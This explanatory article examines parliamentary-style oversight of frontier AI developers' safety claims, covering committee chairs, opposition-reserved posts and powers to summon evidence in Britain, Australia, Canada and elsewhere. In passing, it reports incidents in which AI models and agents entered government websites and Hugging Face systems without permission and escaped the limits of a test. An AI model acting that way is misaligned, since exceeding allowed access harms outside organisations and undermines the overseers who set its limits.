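# Independent parliamentary-style oversight of frontier AI safety claims

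## What a safety claim is and why a government may not be the best body to check it

Independent oversight of AI safety claims means that an outside party that the developer did not choose checks what the developer has said about the risks of its systems. Parliamentary-style oversight does this with institutions that legislatures already use to watch governments: committees that question witnesses in public, some chaired by someone from outside the governing party, and officials such as auditors general, who report to the legislature rather than to ministers. In most countries, developers still largely judge their own claims. The British and Australian parliaments took up the matter in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during training or testing.

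### What developers claim

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company can lose this status as the state of the art advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" while its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, a safeguard or a practice keeps a stated risk below a stated level. Developers make these claims mainly in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is released with a model and reports the developer's tests and the risks it found. A safety framework is the developer's policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer therefore sets the standard in its safety framework and assesses itself against that standard in the system card.

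Company representatives also make safety claims in person, and these tend to be less precise. When a House of Commons committee questioned four developers in 2026, Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs of the company's deployed models, "we think they are safe and we have mitigations in place". LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* also reports that he conceded that real harm could come from models that help people create biological or chemical weapons. The first statement specifies neither a risk nor a level of risk, so nobody could check it unless Anthropic supplied both.

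Even safety claims that state a level may not be comparable between companies. The committee found in *Guardrails for Growth* that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to a summary by SCL, a British association for technology law. Two developers can therefore both truthfully report that they are under their own limits while one runs a much larger risk.

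What a checker has to do depends on what the developer is asserting, and there are four possibilities.

The first is capability, or what a model can do. Booth-Smith told the MPs that Anthropic's Mythos model had been finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't, because a model's failure on a test may only mean the testers did not try hard enough.

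A developer may also make a claim about tendency, meaning how the model usually behaves when it could act either harmfully or harmlessly. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's policy head for the same region, told the committee about a model that fell short on this. He said OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not refuse enough and had not progressed enough in alignment, the fit between what a model does and what people want of it. Evidence for a claim about tendency has to show how often the model behaves a certain way and under what conditions, so a few well-chosen demonstrations prove very little.

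Safeguard claims concern measures around the model, such as filters on dangerous requests, access limits, and monitoring. Claims about Booth-Smith's "mitigations" are of this kind. A safeguard claim can stop being true from one week to the next, since developers change their systems and attackers learn. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment.

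The last kind of claim is about an incident, including what happened, how far it went and when the company knew. OpenAI's experimental models accessed Australian government websites without permission during training, including a Services Australia portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, OpenAI apologised for the incident and for taking several months to identify the problem and inform the government. An outsider cannot rerun an incident to check the company's account, and the developer controls access to the evidence, which is in logs and in the memories of staff.

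A claim that a model is safe normally rests on some mixture of what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what safeguards surround it. If a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, its tendencies and safeguards hardly matter for that risk. Once it can, the claim has to rest entirely on them. Developers have a motive to describe incidents favourably, because incidents show whether earlier safety claims held up.

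Publishing more would help with some of this, but probably not enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also observe that most outside assessment today relies on public information and products, and that developers that grant more access do so by private contract, with substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. This falls short of independent verification, which means checking by a body that the claimant neither controls nor freely selects.

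### The chain from developer to public

In a parliamentary democracy, checking ordinarily relies on a chain of accountability. The developer answers to the government, the government to parliament, and parliament to voters. Information is supposed to pass along this chain to voters, and pressure from them back to the developer.

In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' voluntary cooperation, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the speed of AI progress. On 30 November he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the select committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the institute believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Committees also request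 information themselves. In September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for an update on recent AI matters. The first item in the letter, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was the July episode in which OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped the limits of a test.

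The chain can be slow. An Australian Senate committee on AI delivered its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. Under the one-year definition above, a model that was at the frontier when the committee reported could have fallen behind it before the government responded.

Information about safety testing can also reach the government without reaching parliament. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to give the British institute their models for testing before release. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concern at suggestions that some had not done so. The committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to identify and name any that had refused and to report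 their reasons. MPs were asking ministers for information that parliament had no way to obtain itself.

None of this implies that parliament should decide how much risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for Growth* would leave that decision to ministers, because they are accountable to parliament, and would have the institute supply the technical evidence and a separate regulator enforce the decision. According to SCL's summary, it says firms, parliament and the public have a right to be told who sets the limits, what evidence supports them, how anyone can contest them, and which body intervenes when a developer exceeds one.

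### Why a government may not press

The chain depends heavily on its second link, and a government can have reasons of its own to leave a developer alone.

Money is the obvious one. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* describes a government that wants Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment and that relies on voluntary agreements to examine models before release. So the same ministers are courting the companies and asking them for favours. The sums at stake are large: the Commons committee calculated from OECD productivity estimates that AI could leave the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. (The committee itself drew the opposite lesson, that safeguards would give businesses the confidence to adopt AI. A minister with a factory or a data centre to announce next month may see it differently.)

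Procurement creates a similar conflict of interest on a smaller scale, because a ministry that runs its services on a developer's model has to justify that choice if a checker finds the model unsafe. The conflict is stronger when a government uses AI for national security. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI proposed requiring companies that train frontier models in the country to give early access to the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency. The proposal has sensible defensive reasons, but an agency that wants a capability early is not a disinterested judge of whether anyone should build it.

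Rivalry between states is another problem. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, says President Trump has made victory over China in AI a top economic and security priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Countries without frontier developers of their own depend on those that have them. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary inquiry says Australian researchers and companies briefly lost access to the most advanced models in June 2026, when the United States restricted their use to its own nationals. British MPs warned in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that the UK could lose access to critical technology in the same way. Neither body connects this risk to safety checks, but a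 government that fears losing access has a reason to avoid offending the companies that make the models and the state that hosts them.

The British AI bill is the best-documented case of such a motive at work. The Labour Party's manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and in November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within the next year. One main purpose was to turn the developers' voluntary promise to submit models for testing into a legal duty. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that anonymous Labour sources then told *The Guardian* that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer to try to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether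 the missing bill was a response to American criticism of Europe's approach. There was still no bill in December 2025. LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributed the delay to "competing priorities".

The delay is documented, but the alleged motive rests on unnamed sources, and "competing priorities" could explain the delay just as well. The MP who pressed the point in public belonged to the governing party, so opposition chairs are evidently not the only ones who will ask about it.

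A serious objection to all this is that ministers take the blame when things go wrong, and they know it. Neither the British nor the Australian government appears to be controlled by the industry. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham had to tell MPs that the attackers had apparently used AI tools. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced in the same session a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and called for independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks. He had also questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. Australia's government moved faster still. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that on 10 November, weeks after the news about OpenAI's models and the government websites,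 it announced mandatory safety requirements for frontier developers, including independent evaluation.

Still, in both countries the firmest steps followed an event that voters could see. Most of the harms a system card covers have not happened yet, and a minister who expects a few years in office may never have to answer for a small chance of a very large accident. Fear of blame can also give a minister who has vouched for a model a reason to keep contrary findings quiet. The institute's letter reached the public because the Prime Minister asked for its publication, and a different prime minister might not have asked. There is therefore a case for a check outside government even if ministers are careful and independent of industry, because their interest in finding fault comes and goes.

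### Who else could check, and independent of whom

Three kinds of body could do some of the checking. Parliamentary committees can question developers and ministers in public and publish their conclusions, but they cannot test a model. An officer of parliament, such as an auditor general, reports to the legislature and not to ministers, and could establish, for example, whether a state institute had run the tests that a minister told parliament about. Technical checkers (state institutes, verifiers with a public licence and private evaluators) test models or audit developers. They can examine the claim itself, but they may have no power to make anyone act on their findings. The British institute, for example, has no statutory power, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out.

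People on every side of the debate call for "independent" checks, but a checker can be independent of the developer, of the government, or of both. No developer owns the AI Security Institute, but it is part of the government and briefs the Prime Minister. A private evaluator working under a developer's contract may be independent of ministers but still depend on the developer for its next job. A committee is formally separate from both, but if the governing party holds the chair and most of the seats, its independence from ministers depends on the character of its members. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free of both commercial and political influence. Both matter because a developer and a government can want the same thing, such as the release of a model before a rival country has one, and a checker who answers to either then faces the same pressure.

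A committee's independence depends largely on its chair and its rules. A non-governing chair comes from an opposition party or from no party. A reserved chair must, by rule or custom, go to such a member. This requirement may be in standing orders, which a chamber makes for itself and can usually change by simple majority, or it may be only a convention, which politicians follow without an enforceable written rule. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary majority decision.

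A committee also has a remit, which sets the subjects, departments and bodies it may examine. The Commons science committee's remit, as printed in Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), begins with the spending, administration and policy of a named ministry, so the committee examines a developer mostly through what ministers do about that developer. Governments also reorganise ministries. By September 2026 the AI minister's post belonged partly to a merged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the former Business and Trade Committee had taken the merged name. Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence has a remit set by subject. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) lists the economic, legal, security and social dimensions of AI among the matters the committee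 may examine.

Neither Britain nor Australia appears to have created a parliamentary committee on frontier AI with its chair reserved for a non-government member, and whether any other legislature has done so is an open question. The opposition Coalition initiated Australia's AI committee and the government agreed to support it, but the chair went to a government member, Labor's Jo Briskey, with the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam as deputy. A Labor senator, Tony Sheldon, had also chaired the 2024 Senate committee, as ScreenHub's *'Unprecedented theft'* shows. The joint committee's final report recommends a standing parliamentary committee on AI, and Piper Alderman's account of the recommendations includes no rule about who would chair it.

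The British committees that examined frontier AI in 2026 had wider remits. Labour MPs chaired the three main ones, on business, science and human rights, while Labour was in government. Liam Byrne had won the chair of the business committee when Labour was in opposition and parliamentary rules allowed only Labour MPs to stand. PoliticsHome reported that he received 216 votes. He still held the chair in 2026, when the committee called in the frontier developers.

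## How a chair is reserved for a non-governing member, and what the chair controls

An opposition member can chair a committee even if no rule reserves the chair for the opposition. Liam Byrne kept the business committee's chair when Labour moved from opposition into government, because the parties allotted it to Labour again after the 2024 election and MPs re-elected him. A rule reserving the chair for a non-governing member would have barred him from standing again.

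### From convention to constitution

India reserves the chair by convention, the weakest form of reservation. Its Public Accounts Committee examines how the government has spent the money that parliament granted, and since 1967 its chair has normally come from the opposition. No written rule requires this. Under Rule 258 of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, the Speaker appoints the chair from among the committee's members. In the Lok Sabha's *Observation by the Speaker* (1989), the Speaker recalled that the ruling party had supplied every chair from 1950 until 1967, when the Congress Party was re-elected with a much smaller majority. He granted that an opposition chair might be "a very salutary practice", but he called his own power "unfettered". He also doubted that any party qualified as the opposition, because official recognition required a tenth of the seats and the largest group outside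 the government had 28 members. The convention has survived. The Free Press Journal's *Congress Leader KC Venugopal Re-Appointed As Chairperson Of Parliament’s Public Accounts Committee* (2025) reports that an opposition MP will chair the committee for another year.

Britain also relied on convention until 2010, when the House of Commons wrote it into its standing orders. An older edition of Erskine May, the standard manual of British parliamentary practice, describes the Public Accounts chair as coming from the Opposition "by tradition", as quoted in a comparison of national rules on the website of the Malaysian politician Hannah Yeoh. Under UK Parliament's *Election of select committee chairs* (2022), the current text of Standing Order 122B, no MP may stand for the chair of Public Accounts or of Standards "unless his party is that of the official Opposition". The 2010 version covered only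 Public Accounts. The official Opposition is the largest party outside government, so this wording also excludes smaller opposition parties and independents.

Canada's default is the opposite. Under Standing Order 106(2), as given in the House of Commons of Canada's *Committees*, an older annotated edition of the rules, the chair of a standing or special committee "shall be a Member of the government party". The chairs of three committees must instead belong to the Official Opposition: Public Accounts; Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics; and Government Operations and Estimates. The Commons' joint chair of the committee that scrutinises regulations must too. A new Canadian committee on AI would therefore have a government chair unless the House added it to the exceptions.

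A standing order is firmer than a convention because officials apply it, so a clerk can refuse the nomination of an MP from the wrong party. But the chamber that made the order can change it in an afternoon. A Commons rule bars anyone from chairing the same committee for more than two Parliaments or eight years, whichever is longer. MPs extended this limit in 2018, when several sitting chairs risked losing their posts, and set it aside for the whole Parliament after the 2019 election. The Hansard Society's *How are Select Committee Chairs elected?* describes the limit as flexible "to the point of non-existence".

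Under section 9 of the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly and Executive Reform (Assembly Opposition) Act (Northern Ireland) 2016*, standing orders "must make provision for the rights of the Opposition to chair" any committee that considers public accounts. Because this requirement is in statute, the Assembly cannot lawfully remove the right through an ordinary change to standing orders while the Act is in force. Northern Ireland shares ministries among all the larger parties, and a party big enough for one can decline it, so the Act also has to define the Opposition. A party qualifies if it has no minister and either had a right to nominate one or holds at least 8% of the seats.

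Under this definition, parties "may" form an Opposition, but section 9 has no fallback if none does. The Act also lets parties form an Opposition mainly when ministries are being filled, so a party that left government later could have missed its chance. agendaNi's *Changes to Assembly Opposition standing orders* reports that in October 2020 the Assembly amended its rules to let a party join the Opposition up to two years after an executive is formed.

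Section 119 of Trinidad and Tobago's constitution, as reproduced in the Parliament of Trinidad and Tobago's *Public Accounts Committee*, gives the chair to an opposition member of the lower house, provided that there is one who agrees to serve. The drafters evidently considered boycotts, because if the opposition members of the lower house refuse, the post goes to an opposition senator, and if those senators also refuse, to one of a separate group of senators whom the President appoints. Section 119 also creates a second accounts committee, for public enterprises. Its chair goes to a senator appointed on the Leader of the Opposition's advice, according to the Parliament of Trinidad and Tobago's *Public Accounts (Enterprises) Committee*.

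Section 2 of the Trinidad and Tobago constitution voids any law inconsistent with it, so neither a standing order nor an ordinary Act can give these chairs to the governing party. The strength of this protection depends on the majority needed to amend the constitution, because a constitution that an ordinary majority can amend gives little more protection than a statute.

All these rules reserve the chair of a committee that examines public money, and a few also reserve the chairs of committees on official conduct, privacy or regulations. None reserves the chair of a committee on science or technology. An opposition chair under the British rules would therefore examine an AI safety claim indirectly, by asking whether the AI Security Institute had spent its budget well or whether a ministry had checked a model before buying it. A committee with no reserved chair would usually examine the claim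 itself.

### Who picks the person

Reserving a chair settles the party. Somebody still has to choose the person, and here a governing majority can regain some influence.

In the Commons, the whole House elects the chair. Until 2010 most select committees elected their own chairs, and since the government normally had a majority on each, its whips (the party managers) had considerable say in the result. The House of Commons Reform Committee (2009), set up after the MPs' expenses scandal, recommended a secret ballot of all MPs instead. A candidate now needs signatures from fifteen MPs in their own party, or a tenth of the party's MPs if that is fewer. MPs rank the candidates, and the one with the fewest votes drops out each round until someone has more than half.

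Government MPs help to decide which opposition MP will scrutinise the government. In 2024, three candidates stood for chair of Public Accounts (Geddes and Holden Bates, 2024, *Select committee chair elections*). All had to be Conservatives, and Labour's large majority could settle which of them won. The MP Desmond Swayne thinks it is a strength that candidates must canvass across the House, because the winner is everyone's choice and owes less to a party. He seems right that this makes chairs more independent of their own party. But government MPs may prefer the mildest candidate, although the secret ballot makes it hard for whips to organise this. An opposition party can avoid the problem by agreeing on one candidate, who then wins without a vote, as the Liberal Democrats did for all three of their chairs in 2024.

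In Canada the members of each committee elect the chair, by secret ballot if there is more than one nominee. The clerk destroys the ballots and never reveals the count. On a committee with a reserved chair, government members can still choose among the Official Opposition members on it. This gives them more influence than under the British method, because only a dozen people vote, all picked for the committee by their parties. British committees drawn from both Houses also elect their own chairs, as Erskine May's *Procedure* explains, so a new joint committee on AI would probably have a government chair if the government had a majority on it.

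In Northern Ireland, the leader of the largest Opposition party nominates the chair, and the leader of the second-largest nominates the deputy chair. If the Opposition is a single party, the deputy leader nominates the deputy chair. The governing parties have no vote. This carries a different risk, because the opposition leader can reward loyalty and no other party can object to a nominee who only wants to embarrass ministers.

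The Indian method, appointment by the Speaker, gives the majority a less visible influence, since the majority normally elects the Speaker. In his 1989 statement, the Speaker defended choosing P. Kolandaivelu over Jaipal Reddy, whom opposition leaders wanted. He said that the practice since 1967 had followed no consistent order among the opposition groups, and that smaller parties had sometimes been preferred to larger ones. The opposition leaders threatened to resign from every financial committee. When one MP asked how Kolandaivelu could count as an opposition member at all, the Speaker answered only that he had already given his reasons. A rule that reserves the post for "the opposition" without naming a party thus lets whoever appoints the chair choose a friendly member from any opposition party.

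Another method gives each party chairs in proportion to its seats. The German Bundestag uses this method among its parliamentary groups, and the Federal Constitutional Court has ruled on whether a group can insist on its share. The Commons uses it for the chairs that no rule reserves. The Speaker tells the party leaders how many chairs each party should have, and the whips negotiate which ones each party gets. In 2024 Labour took 18, the Conservatives five and the Liberal Democrats three.

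Proportional shares guarantee the opposition some chairs, but not any particular one. By strong tradition the governing party keeps the Treasury and Foreign Affairs committees, but the rules don't prevent an opposition party from bargaining for the science committee, much as the Liberal Democrats obtained health and the environment. Britain could have a non-governing chair scrutinising AI policy after its next election, and lose that chair five years later, without any change to its standing orders.

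None of the British methods deals with a chair who changes sides. The Hansard Society notes that standing orders have no provision for removing a chair who leaves the party to which the House allotted the post.

### A chair that no governing party may hold

The Backbench Business Committee, which chooses subjects for debates in time set aside for ordinary MPs, has the British rule closest to a general bar on chairs from governing parties. Standing Order 122D, set out in UK Parliament's *Election of Chair of Backbench Business Committee* (2022), excludes any candidate whose party "is represented in Her Majesty's Government". Members of any other party may stand, and the wording does not exclude independents. The post had no such bar when the Commons created it in June 2010. MPs added one on 12 March 2012, and the Speaker applied it that May, according to Hansard's *Thursday 10th May 2012*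 (2012).

Candidates also need between twenty and twenty-five signatures, at least ten from governing parties and at least ten from elsewhere. This gives the government side a mild veto. To keep a candidate out, whips would have to dissuade nearly all their MPs from signing, which is harder in a large party than in a small one.

Until 2026 the chair was elected for one parliamentary session at a time, which is roughly a year. On 28 April 2026 the Commons agreed to elect the chair for the whole Parliament, on the same day as it elects other chairs. The government proposed the change after two committees had asked for it, and MPs passed it without a recorded vote. The rules on eligibility and signatures did not change. The sitting chair, the Conservative Bob Blackman, had been elected for only one session, so the House needed another election in May to cover the rest of the Parliament. According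 to Hansard's *Speaker's Statement* (2026), he was the only candidate.

Longer terms give the chair more freedom to displease ministers, who no longer have a yearly chance to encourage a rival. In the debate, recorded in Hansard, Blackman said earlier governments had kept the yearly elections because "members of the awkward squad" had got onto the committee and caused trouble. He suspected that the present government felt able to allow longer terms because it controlled its own members on the committee.

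### What the chair decides alone

Control of the members matters because a chair has little formal power. UK Parliament's *Role and powers of select committee chairs*, part of a guide for MPs, describes the job as one of influence. Between meetings the chair directs the committee's staff, talks to ministers and meets outside groups that want an inquiry. The chair also represents the committee in public. Most committees let the chair make routine decisions, such as when to meet and how to organise a hearing. The chair can also send letters, as the science committee's chair did to the AI minister in September 2026.

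The chair normally decides when to call meetings, but in Canada any four members can force one within five days by signing a request that states their reasons. This stops a government chair from avoiding a subject by not calling a meeting, but it also lets government members force a meeting that an opposition chair would rather delay.

The chair decides who speaks next, but the committee can fix the order of questioning by vote. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #1 for Public Accounts in the 42nd Parliament* records a dispute over this order at the first meeting of Canada's Public Accounts Committee after the 2015 election. The Conservative Pierre Poilievre moved that the official opposition should question witnesses first. Liberal members, whose party was in government, refused to support the motion. One of them, Alexandra Mendès, observed that the government side normally leads when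 the chair comes from the opposition. The chair, also a Conservative, could not help Poilievre and told the meeting, "This committee makes the decisions." When the chair is reserved for the opposition, the opposition may therefore lose the opening round, which Poilievre thought set the tone for everything after it.

The chair's most valuable customary right is probably writing the first draft of the report. In the Commons the chair presents this draft, and rival drafts are rare. The rule in the Australian Capital Territory, printed in the record of the ACT Legislative Assembly (2013), makes drafting the chair's duty. If another member offers a draft, the committee must first decide which one to work from. Whoever writes the first draft decides what the other members have to argue about, and members who are tired leave much of the text unchallenged.

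Finally, the chair may have a casting vote. Hansard records that in 1836 the Commons resolved that the chair of a select committee can vote only when the other votes are equal. The mover thought an ordinary vote would give the chair too much weight in so small a body. Canada has the same rule, but Australian Senate chairs have an ordinary vote. The Australian Senate's *Standing and Select Committees* notes that the resolutions setting up committees commonly give the chair a casting vote as well.

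Every other important decision needs a majority of those voting. The committee, not its chair, chooses inquiries, has the power to send for people and documents, and adopts reports. It also decides whether to admit the public to hearings, and a Commons committee almost always agrees to do so at its first meeting, according to UK Parliament's *Private and public select committee meetings*. It must discuss its inquiries and draft reports in private.

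### Eleven members, six from the government

Suppose a Commons committee has eleven members: an opposition chair, four other non-government MPs and six from the governing party. A developer has released a model and claims in its system card that filters keep the model from giving serious help to anyone making a biological weapon. Ministers have praised the company. The chair doubts the claim, and the subject falls within the committee's remit.

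The chair can immediately meet outside scientists, send questions to the developer and the minister, and ask the staff to read the system card. None of this requires a vote, so the six cannot prevent it. They can say publicly that the chair does not speak for them, and the developer can decline to answer.

The whole committee decides on a formal inquiry in a private meeting, where the six government members can vote for a different subject. If everyone attends and votes with their party, the chair's proposal loses six to four, since the chair has no ordinary vote. If one government member changes sides, the vote ties at five to five, and the chair's casting vote carries the inquiry.

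With these numbers, giving the opposition the chair makes the government's majority slightly safer against absences. If one government member is away, the government still wins five to four, and it takes two absences to produce a tie. If the governing party held the chair, its other five members would face five opponents, and one absence among them would lose the vote. Under the Australian Senate's arrangement, where the chair has both an ordinary and a casting vote, a single government absence would let the opposition win.

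If the inquiry goes ahead, the chair and staff arrange the hearing and invite the developer. The six could take these delegated decisions back, but they would have to do so deliberately and risk looking foolish. If the developer refuses to attend, the chair needs a majority to summon it, which gives the six another chance to stop the inquiry.

Government members could not stop the hearing by boycotting it. A committee of eleven needs only three members present, and UK Parliament's *Meeting procedures* confirms that the chair counts towards that minimum. The five non-government members could therefore meet alone and win any vote they held. Government members do better to attend, because they can then use their share of the questions on friendly topics or vote to hear the developer in private. The developer may well ask for a private hearing, sometimes with good reason, because details of how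 its filters work could help people defeat them.

Next the chair presents a draft report, which might conclude, for example, that the published tests do not support the claim. The six government members cannot keep the draft from the committee, but they can amend it. UK Parliament's *Considering and amending reports* describes how a committee that cannot agree goes through the text paragraph by paragraph and votes. By six votes to four, the committee could change "do not support" to "would benefit from further evidence". Committees try hard to agree, and the vast majority of reports pass without a vote. The chair therefore has to decide how much of the conclusion to give up to get unanimous support. An opposition chair has more reason than most to compromise, since ministers can dismiss a report that only their opponents supported.

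If no compromise is possible, the six can reject the chair's text, and the committee then has no finding against the developer. But they cannot easily hide the disagreement, because the committee publishes minutes with the report that record the votes on it. A member can also submit an alternative report, which goes into those minutes if the committee votes it down. Canadian committees can choose whether to attach dissenting opinions. Where dissents are barred, as in India's financial committees, a determined majority can prevent anything from being published. India's Speaker in 1989 complained that the Public Accounts Committee had failed to finish a report because its chair and most of its members could not agree.

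Removing the chair is the one thing the six cannot do alone. UK Parliament's *Resignation or removal of chairs of select committees* (2022) requires ten sitting days' notice of a motion of no confidence. If the motion goes to a formal vote, a majority of the whole committee must support it, including at least two members of its largest party and at least one from another party. The six are a majority but would still need the vote of one of the four other non-government MPs. They also cannot try until six months after the chair's election, and if they fail, they cannot try again for a year.

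## How a committee obtains evidence from an AI developer

A committee normally asks an AI developer for evidence before ordering the company to provide it. Most of what legislators learned from developers in 2026 came from people who had agreed to talk. The power to compel evidence matters when a company is unwilling to appear or to hand over a particular document.

### Invitations and written questions

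The British Business and Trade Committee took up AI safety late, in an inquiry about jobs and productivity. According to the inquiry's web page, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the committee stopped taking written submissions on 3 April 2026 and held public sessions in April, June and July. A Microsoft executive appeared, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta did. On 22 September, after the summer's incidents, the committee sent those four companies ten questions. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that the questions covered compulsory safety tests, the AI Security Institute's access to models and training data, and the personal liability of executives who approve a release. The committee gave the companies a week to say whether they would attend a hearing, and asked for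 written answers beforehand.

MPs sent invitations, which anyone may decline, to the companies that LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* describes as "summoned". Google and OpenAI refused to attend a UK committee session in 2025. A year later, OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, did attend. The committees had the same powers both times, but the companies' interests had probably changed, because MPs were now working out what a law on frontier AI should contain. Google also had no fixed policy of refusing. A UK Parliament transcript shows its representative Roxanne Carter answering another committee's questions on AI and copyright.

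Written questions suit a committee that wants comparable answers. In September 2025 the Commons Treasury Committee wrote to six technology firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI in finance. It asked how they prepared for system failures and how they would respond if the government designated them critical suppliers, according to City AM's *UK Treasury questions OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta over AI in financial services*. The Treasury Committee (2025) published the replies on 9 October, about a week after they were due, so anyone could compare the companies' answers.

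A company's lawyers can respond to a written question by answering a slightly different one. On 10 August 2026 Representative Casar's office released a letter from Democratic members of the US House asking OpenAI 23 questions about the July incident, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied on 2 September that its engineers were building automated shutdown, but did not hand over the incident logs. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office noted that the reply had pointed to a conference talk, a blog post and outside assessments, all already public. Casar's party was in the minority, so he could not compel OpenAI to provide more.

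Public bodies can be slow too. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the head of the AI Security Institute, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had left a request to meet the committee unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs were away. Because the institute is the only part of the British state that tests frontier models, this delay may have hindered the committee more than a company's would have.

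### When a company refuses

If a developer declines an invitation, a British committee can vote to order a named person to attend, and an officer of the House can deliver the summons. The order applies only to people in the United Kingdom, so OpenAI's chief executive can ignore it while he is in San Francisco, but it does apply to staff in the company's London office.

People who defy a summons in Britain also face little penalty. The committee reports the refusal to the House, which can declare it a contempt, an offence against Parliament. The Commons last fined anyone in 1666. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to give evidence to a Commons committee and then defied an order from the whole House. MPs formally admonished him in April 2019, and by the end of July he was a senior adviser to the Prime Minister.

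Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house of the Australian parliament can imprison an offender for up to six months, or fine a person up to A$5,000 and a company up to A$25,000. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day searching its records for misbehaviour by its models. The maximum company fine equals about fifty minutes of that spending. Australian committees, like British ones, also have trouble with witnesses who stay abroad.

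The US Congress is much better placed, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American. Its committees can issue subpoenas, and wilful refusal is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. But to have someone prosecuted, the full chamber must refer the case to the Justice Department, which is part of the executive and may decline to act. The Senate can also ask a court to order compliance. The majority party normally controls subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that this power passes to the Democrats on 3 January 2027, after their victories in the midterm elections, so Casar's party could then demand the logs it failed to get by letter. With a Chinese developer that has no American staff, Congress would be as badly placed as British MPs are with OpenAI.

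The threat of a subpoena can be enough to get a developer to attend a hearing. New York's city council held a hearing on AI risk on 5 October 2026, and its Speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend even after it was subpoenaed, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

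### The Facebook documents

The best-known British case of compulsion against a technology company is from 2018, when the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee was investigating disinformation. Its chair, Damian Collins, belonged to the governing Conservative Party. He repeatedly asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to give evidence, and the committee warned that it would summon him the next time he entered the country, but he never came.

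The committee obtained internal Facebook emails through a third party. Six4Three, a small American app company, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained the emails, which the court had sealed. When Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, was in London on business in November 2018, the committee ordered him to produce the documents. He held back, so the Serjeant at Arms, the officer who enforces the House's orders, had him escorted to Parliament, where he was told he risked a fine or prison. He then handed them over. In December the committee published about 250 pages, including evidence that Facebook had kept giving favoured companies access to data about users' friends after closing it to others. Facebook objected that the papers gave only one side of a lawsuit, which was fair given their source, but the emails were real.

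The committee needed a good deal of luck to get the papers, because it relied on an outsider who held them, had a grievance and happened to be staying in a London hotel. Still, frontier developers also leave papers with contractors, evaluators, former staff and others, some of whom live in Britain or pass through it. The AI Security Institute holds test results as well, but obtaining them is politically difficult. A committee generally needs an order of the whole House to obtain a ministry's papers against a minister's wishes, and the government has a majority in the House.

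In 2019, Canada's ethics committee summoned Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. The committee's chair is reserved for the opposition, and Bob Zimmer, a Conservative, held it under a Liberal government. Neither executive appeared. Facebook sent less senior people, and the committee resolved to summon the two again if they ever entered Canada. Having an opposition chair therefore did not extend the committee's power to compel witnesses from abroad. It is unclear whether the committee has since obtained useful evidence from a frontier AI developer.

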